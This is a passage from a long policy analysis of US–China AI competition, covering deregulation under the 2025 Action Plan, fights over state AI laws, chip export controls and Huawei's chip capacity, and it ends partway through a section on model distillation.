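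## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the argument that regulation helps China

The effect of competition with China is easier to see in American politics than in when American developers release their models. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cited this competition as a reason to remove rules on AI, approve data centres faster and override state laws. It argues that anything that slows American developers helps Chinese ones. That argument holds only if several other claims about China, regulation and technological leads are true.

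### Executive Order 14179 and the Action Plan

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. The order required agencies to identify actions they had taken under Biden's order that might obstruct this aim, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

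The order does not mention China, and Trump signed it four days before R1 shook the stock market, so the market alarm cannot have caused it. On the day of the market fall, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that R1 proved Trump right, arguing that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the post as an early example of using China's progress to argue against regulation.

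The White House published the plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. Under the plan, agencies were to repeal rules that hinder AI, review the Federal Trade Commission's past AI cases, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding (AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The White House wrote that Biden's executive order on AI had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime. If most of the burden still lay in the future, revoking the order cannot have saved developers much time.

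Faster permits were more likely to speed up AI development, because American cloud companies lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. The plan proposed exempting many data-centre projects from full environmental review, extending a fast-track federal permit process to them, and offering them federal land. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order on data-centre permits that replaced a January 2025 order by Biden. Biden's order had also aimed to make the United States more competitive in AI, so some federal help for data centres would probably have come anyway.

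The White House also wanted American open-weight models to become world standards, though it left developers to decide whether to release them. It proposed helping start-ups and academics rent compute. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month, but Altman had said half a year earlier that the company needed a new approach to open models. The plan also proposed exporting packages of American chips, models, software and standards to allied countries so that they would not turn to rivals.

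Alongside deregulation, the plan called for research into how models work and how to control them, and for CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek two months later. The White House also named slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI.

Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. Agencies had turned several of them into working programmes by its first anniversary, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*. By then the administration's policy had begun to change. After Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, officials considered requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in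 Real Time* reports. The danger from those abilities had led officials to consider delaying releases, which the argument that regulation helps China would rule out.

### The dispute over state laws

States have passed AI laws while Congress has not. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Sacks said that a patchwork of 50 state regimes threatened to "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

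Congress has so far rejected this argument. In May 2025 the House voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) notes that Republican senator Marsha Blackburn was instrumental in defeating it and that Republican-led Texas has its own AI law.

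Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws, but its review was still stalled in May 2026.

The clearest change came in Colorado, whose 2024 law regulated the use of AI in important decisions. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but they do not show that the original law was invalid.

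The Justice Department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on tools that turn photographs of people into fake nudes, as The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn* reports. In September a court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Such a ban would hardly slow the development of frontier models, so the federal campaign extends well beyond laws that could affect America's lead over China.

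Congress is now less likely to override state AI laws. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the main House bill on frontier AI, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

### Whether China is racing for the same prize

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. His argument depends on four premises: China is pursuing the same goal, regulation significantly slows American developers, the delay is long enough to determine which country leads, and the lead lasts.

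Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races to AGI, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They object that this reasoning underestimates the dangers of racing. If those dangers cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each country would want to race only if the other did, so what China is actually doing matters a great deal.

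Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research by the AI governance scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues and argues that the race to AGI is largely American. China's AI Plus policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may just mean a widely useful technology.

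Chinese leaders do talk about competition. In 2018 President Xi Jinping called on China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. These remarks show that China wants to lead in AI and depend less on foreign suppliers, but they don't show that it has a plan to build AGI first.

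Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, except for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

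Transformer replies that such companies have only a fraction of their American rivals' money, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu and DeepSeek have raised more since then, but still far less than OpenAI. This evidence suggests that a few Chinese companies want AGI but that their government has not organised the country around it. The government's position could change with little warning, because it makes its decisions in private.

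American officials also disagree about what winning would mean. Many of Biden's advisers feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, and they focused on restricting China's access to chips. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The evidence for a race is strongest under Sacks's definition, since Chinese developers are clearly competing for the same users with cheap or free models. Losing that race would also matter least, because two countries can share a market and the loser can win customers back.

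Describing AI development as a race could also help to start one. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One person's remark is weak evidence, but China had already loosened its draft AI rules in 2023, partly because of American competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive dominance a dangerous fiction because it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

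### How much time regulation costs

Alexander estimated the cost of the two most discussed safety bills of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The bills focus on the largest developers and require them to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. He put the cost of testing at $25 million for a company such as OpenAI, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staffing, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for future rules, such as outside audits.

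He also estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount of time, the time that a rule costs is:

Time lost = (1 to 2 years) × log₁₀(new training cost ÷ old training cost)

The table applies this formula to Alexander's estimate and to some heavier burdens. The last row uses his figure for what would happen if the United States allowed large sales of advanced chips to China.

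| Change | American compute advantage afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| One rule that adds 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| Ten such rules, each adding 10% to the total | 3.9 times | 5–10 months |
| Large chip sales to China | about 2 times | 8–17 months |

If Alexander's figures are roughly right, the 2025 bills would have had almost no effect on a lead of six to twelve months. He accepts that many heavier rules could change the outcome of a close race. But he finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules because of China, including Sacks, also want to sell China more chips, which would reduce the lead far more.

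His estimate covers the cost of training a model, so it applies less well to rules that delay a model's release. More compute cannot recover the time a developer spends waiting for approval. Under China's own rules, for example, Baidu had to hold back its Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment, Ó hÉigeartaigh found. Sacks was therefore wrong to imply that China would never hamper its own developers, although most leading Chinese models later passed the assessment within weeks.

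Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that good regulation can even speed companies up by making the rules predictable. He points out that the median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set up a better-funded system with fixed deadlines. This shows that regulators can work faster, but the example fits AI poorly because a 9.9-month wait would use up most or all of the American lead.

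Rules on the use of AI may matter more than rules on its development. Colorado's original law required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks that such duties could discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and that China most hopes to win on adoption. This is the most plausible form of the claim that regulation helps China, but nobody has measured the effect well. CCIA estimated that overriding state laws would speed up adoption and so bring in an extra $561 billion in federal tax revenue by 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

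Some safety rules could protect the American lead. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they guard unreleased models against theft, and better security would make it harder for Chinese spies to copy the models.

### Whether lost time decides the race and a lead lasts

If regulation delayed American developers by six months, the best Chinese models would be level with theirs or at most six months behind. The United States would still have more compute and more money, so the delay would not necessarily determine who leads afterwards. American developers regained a clear lead within months of R1's release. The delay would be decisive only if the country ahead at a particular moment could stay ahead.

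Abiri argues that no such moment has come, because AI advantages disappear too quickly. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This happened even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 and Chinese companies only $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to falling costs, open publication and researchers who change jobs.

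These figures overstate how much of the lead has gone. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink. A follower can also match each American model within a year of its release and still be up to a year behind. The United States has kept a lead of some months by continually producing new models, even though each is soon matched. A delay could shorten that lead, but it would not permanently decide which country is ahead.

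Supporters of racing answer that AI will soon improve itself, which would make even a small lead permanent. The leader would then use its AI to develop weapons that could disable a rival's defences. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive.

Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That early forecast looks doubtful, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 still ranked just below the best American models in July 2026. Self-improvement may still make a lead permanent, but it had not done so by then.

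The dominance doctrine is the strongest premise for racing, but it is also a strong reason for caution, because racing is more dangerous if the doctrine is right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that expects a rival's AGI to dominate it has a reason to attack before the AGI is ready. A developer that cut safety work to save a few months would also be doing so just as its systems became hardest to control.

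### The lobbying history and who benefits

American companies were citing competition with China to seek public money and oppose regulation long before DeepSeek released a model. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI by warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

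Opponents of AI safety regulation then adopted the argument. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

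OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan. It used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. The administration later sought to speed up permits and act against state laws. In March 2026 it agreed with the companies that training on copyrighted work is legal, but left the decision to the courts.

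It is less certain that lobbying caused these decisions, because several of Trump's advisers came from the same circles as the lobbyists and probably agreed with them already. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Lobbying has not always worked. The Senate rejected the ten-year ban almost unanimously, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had asked for a veto. Companies have since turned to elections. A political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that the fund believes would help China.

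Different companies gain from different versions of the argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta benefit from lighter rules, military suppliers such as Scale AI and Palantir from larger defence budgets, and investors in chips and power from new data centres. Aschenbrenner started a fund for such investments soon after publishing his warning about China, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic cites China in support of strict chip controls, which would hold back some of its competitors. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling American chips widely, which would increase Nvidia's sales.

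These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they do not make the claims false. Critics of the race narrative also have connections. For example, Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that helped shape Biden's China policy, and has close links with Anthropic.

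## US chip export controls and China's own chips

Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, in force since October 2022, are the most direct American attempt to slow Chinese AI. Supporters argue that the controls hold Chinese developers back, while critics argue that they push China to use chips more efficiently, share its models and build its own chip industry. There is fairly strong evidence that the controls are slowing Chinese developers now, and much of any benefit to China would come after 2030.

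### What China cannot yet make

The compute used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developers also need chips for serving users and running experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out that developers discover more efficient training methods through experiments, so a company with few chips also finds fewer of these methods.

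In an AI chip, logic circuits do the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside them, supplies the data. China is behind in making both.

Lithography machines print logic circuits by using light to draw patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and China cannot legally buy them, as Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to build up fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. The research group Epoch AI calculates that SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced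 lithography machines until after 2030.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit on China's AI chip production for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, is therefore fitting about half of its 2026 chips with slower memory.

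### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The first rules, in October 2022, banned sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1. A year after the first rules, the government began judging chips by their computing power per unit of area instead of the speed of their connections, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. This brought the H800 under the controls. The government also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying chips through intermediaries.

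The official purpose of the controls has broadened. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting chips "critical for military advantage". According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December 2024 rules, which added HBM, also aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its chip industry.

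In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and capped the number most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration also warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere risked breaking American export law.

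Trump changed his policy on chip sales to China several times. In 2025 his administration first required licences for the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia made for China, leaving Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. It later let sales resume, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

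The US government formally changed its policy on H200 exports to China in January 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It would consider applications case by case, cap shipments at half of what American customers received, and collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

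The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because it would not approve large imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

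McGuire had interpreted Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. That explanation became less convincing when Washington offered better chips and Beijing restricted those too. Both decisions are consistent with a wish to reserve the Chinese market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not clearly cover foreign data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models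 in South-East Asian data centres.

BIS released a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out its main terms:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data centres anywhere in the world | A licence for advanced chips if the centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of processing performance |
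| Linked data centres | Count as one for this limit |
| Work done for China by others | Counts if a non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company |
| Centres already above the limit | Must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | A licence for most imports of advanced chips, with an exemption for American-owned companies that file reports |
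| Systems that only recommend products or content | Exempt, if the supplier reports them |

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million H800 chip-hours for V3. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 750 H100s could have supplied that in about five months. If training needs have since grown at the rate McGuire gives, a comparable model would now take those chips more than seven years. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but these would suit experiments and serving customers better than training.

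The rule may be open to legal challenge. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported resistance from industry groups and foreign governments.

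China's foreign ministry called the new restrictions economic coercion and said they violated understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's rare earths are an obvious source of leverage.

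### How far the controls slow Chinese developers

Huawei makes far less computing power than Nvidia on every available estimate, but the figures measure different things:

| Source | Comparison | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | Huawei makes 0.8, 2 and 4 million chips in those years |
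| McGuire, middle case | The same | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 | Huawei makes half as many |
| Epoch AI | The same | Under 4% in 2026 | Huawei makes 1.5 million chips, some with stockpiled or smuggled memory |
| Epoch AI | The same | About 1% until 2028 | Huawei uses only Chinese HBM |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 | 14.3 million American, 4.6 million Chinese | Counts every chip equally |
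| Study cited by Anthropic | Total compute available to each country | The United States has 11 times as much | The United States tightens its controls |

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to match the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to match that of 23 million. These estimates are based on theoretical performance, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes its real disadvantage larger. They also leave out other chipmakers, such as Cambricon in China and Google in the United States.

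The three-to-one ratio in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* looks far less severe because it includes chips China had already acquired, many of them American, and does not account for differences in chip power. CSIS argues that the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one place.

The elevenfold figure is the least certain, because Anthropic does not name the study behind it and because it depends on US policy becoming stricter. Anthropic also cites an analysis in which Huawei's output equals 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures match McGuire's, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

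Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. By that rule, CSIS's threefold advantage implies a US lead of about six to twelve months, which matches Amodei's November 2026 estimate of the actual lead. Huawei's output alone, at one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, would imply a lead of 17 to 34 months. The rule is rough, and the match is partly luck because CSIS ignores how powerful each chip is. But the comparison suggests that Chinese developers have stayed close by using many chips besides Huawei's, including imported, smuggled and rented American ones, and by learning from American models.

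By the same method, an elevenfold advantage would imply a lead of about 12 to 25 months. Anthropic predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the remaining gaps in its controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. The November rule is a partial test of this prediction. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, combined with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that the gap could last for some time.

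Chinese executives mostly agree they are short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025, according to McGuire. Executives who want permission to import more chips may exaggerate the shortage, but their companies' decisions support their claims. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

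The American controls are only part of the reason for the shortage. Chan told Congress that Chinese start-ups also lack capital. McGuire had warned that Nvidia might export three million H200s to China in 2026, giving it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028, but Beijing's own restrictions largely prevented this. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about as much processing power as 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of the processing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

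### Whether the controls spur China on

The critics' best evidence concerns open models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted "forks" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in order to use or change it. They counted forks for five weeks before and after each of four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024. Three of these were export-control rules, and the other was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking.

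Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers the study associated with China, and by 0.012 among those it associated with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. It was largest around the decisions that directly limited access to compute. This fits the idea that developers turn to open models they can run themselves when they fear losing access to foreign technology.

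But the study sorted developers by time of day, assigning activity before 6 p.m. to China and later activity to the United States. GitHub's records use Universal Time, so the "Chinese" hours probably include the European working day and the American morning. Other events could also have affected the result. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 rule, and a popular new Chinese model would attract forks with or without export controls.

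Jin and colleagues also found that, after October 2022, Chinese researchers published more papers on saving compute relative to American researchers. But the study counted papers, and Chinese AI research was growing as a whole, so the gap could have widened even if the share of Chinese work devoted to efficiency had stayed the same. Jin and colleagues claim only an association between controls and openness, and they note that Chinese policy was promoting open technology by 2015. The numbers of forks and papers are also weak evidence of whether Chinese models improved.

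The chip shortage has clearly influenced some engineering choices, such as DeepSeek's careful use of the H800. Anthropic argues that the resulting savings in compute have not made up for the shortage, because finding them also takes compute. An American company can also adopt a published Chinese method and run it on many more chips. In May 2026 Anthropic added that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models closed, but Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 two months later suggests that there is no general move away from openness.

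China's chip industry is growing faster under the controls, although its government was already spending heavily on chips years before 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's production of AI chips will almost double in 2026, from 800,000 to 1.5 million. Estimates for 2025 vary widely. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put that year's output at only 200,000, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

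Huawei tries to compensate for its weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Each Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. One Atlas 950 has the theoretical computing power of about 17 Nvidia racks.

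How much of that power a developer can use depends on the work. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed. In the Atlas 950, messages between distant chips pass through several layers of shared connections, where they can be delayed. Mixture-of-experts models may suit the Atlas 950 fairly well, because engineers can spread the experts over many chips and most of the messages between them are tiny. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this system.

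Huawei also cannot build many of these systems. If it used every Ascend 950 that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, it would have about 130. In McGuire's high case, it could have about 600 by the end of 2027, equal to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's current racks. Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 racks by then.

### Who benefits from each argument

Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for months that shutting American companies out would help their Chinese competitors. This is plausible, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to consider Huawei's chips.

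Anthropic competes with the developers that the controls hold back, and Chhabra urged the Senate in December 2025 to block sales of the H200. He also testified that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many AI chips as China. But Nvidia's 4.5 million chips in 2025 were about 22 times Lutnick's low estimate for Huawei and less than six times Epoch AI's estimate. Counting other American chips would raise the ratio, but probably not to a hundred. Chhabra's figure is therefore probably too high, though the gap is still large enough to support Anthropic's case.

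The American government has conflicting interests. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for the remote-access rule for months, while Lutnick, whose department issued it, wanted a milder approach. Trump told reporters that one side did not want to "insult China". The government also earns tariff revenue from H200 sales to China that its security officials distrust.

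China's government wants its companies to have enough compute to compete, but it also wants them to buy Chinese chips. Those aims conflict as long as Huawei cannot meet demand. Chinese officials have reason to describe the controls as futile, because that would encourage the US government to drop them. But they also complain that the controls harm Chinese companies, which implies that the controls work.

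### Losses now and gains later

The two claims are compatible because controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment affect Huawei in opposite ways. Without Nvidia's best chips, Chinese developers have to use more of Huawei's, which brings Huawei revenue and helps its engineers find faults in its software. But the limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) restrict how many chips Huawei can make, so extra demand does little to increase output as long as supply is the bottleneck.

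Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and projects that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as those suppliers expand. But it expects Nvidia's chips to improve faster over that period, so Huawei's output from Chinese memory would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, which is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei plans to start stacking logic circuits in 2030 to make up for SMIC's older process.

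On these figures, the controls leave Chinese developers with less compute for the rest of the decade, even counting the extra chips China makes because of them. That could change in the 2030s if China learns to make advanced lithography machines and its developers have by then adapted their software to Huawei's chips. The case for the controls, including as a way to gain time for safety work, is therefore stronger if the most important advances in AI are expected before 2030. If a longer contest is expected, the risk of creating a stronger Chinese chip industry matters more.

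The controls may also speed up American development slightly. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. If Kress is right, the rule will mostly move chips from Chinese developers to their competitors, and American cloud companies that cannot meet demand will be among the first to get them.

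## Distillation, or training on a rival's model outputs

Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but those developers can also train their models on the outputs of models that run on American companies' chips. American companies and officials accuse them of using this technique, called distillation, on a huge scale. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, American developers speed up their rivals each time they release a better model.

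### What a model's answers can teach

In the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher rates "mat" at 70%, "rug" at 20% and "floor" at 10%. The student learns all three figures, including that "rug" would have been a reasonable choice. A competitor can't do this with a closed model, because the service doesn't reveal the necessary figures, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

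What people now call distillation is cruder. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to write practice problems, clean up data or grade its own model's attempts. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model, which Anthropic and most other developers of closed models forbid, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*

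The benefit of distillation varies widely. Lambert thinks a developer can gain most in a skill for which it has no training process of its own, but a good teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse. A student can also become better than its teacher. Lambert believes Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model, largely because Anthropic had trained Sonnet well on Opus's outputs.

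Distillation is less useful for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind R1. Another company's model can supply the questions and grade the answers, but the model being trained has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute. A company that distils therefore still needs a lot of chips.

### The accusations and China's reply

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's letter, which described Chinese companies combining generated data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

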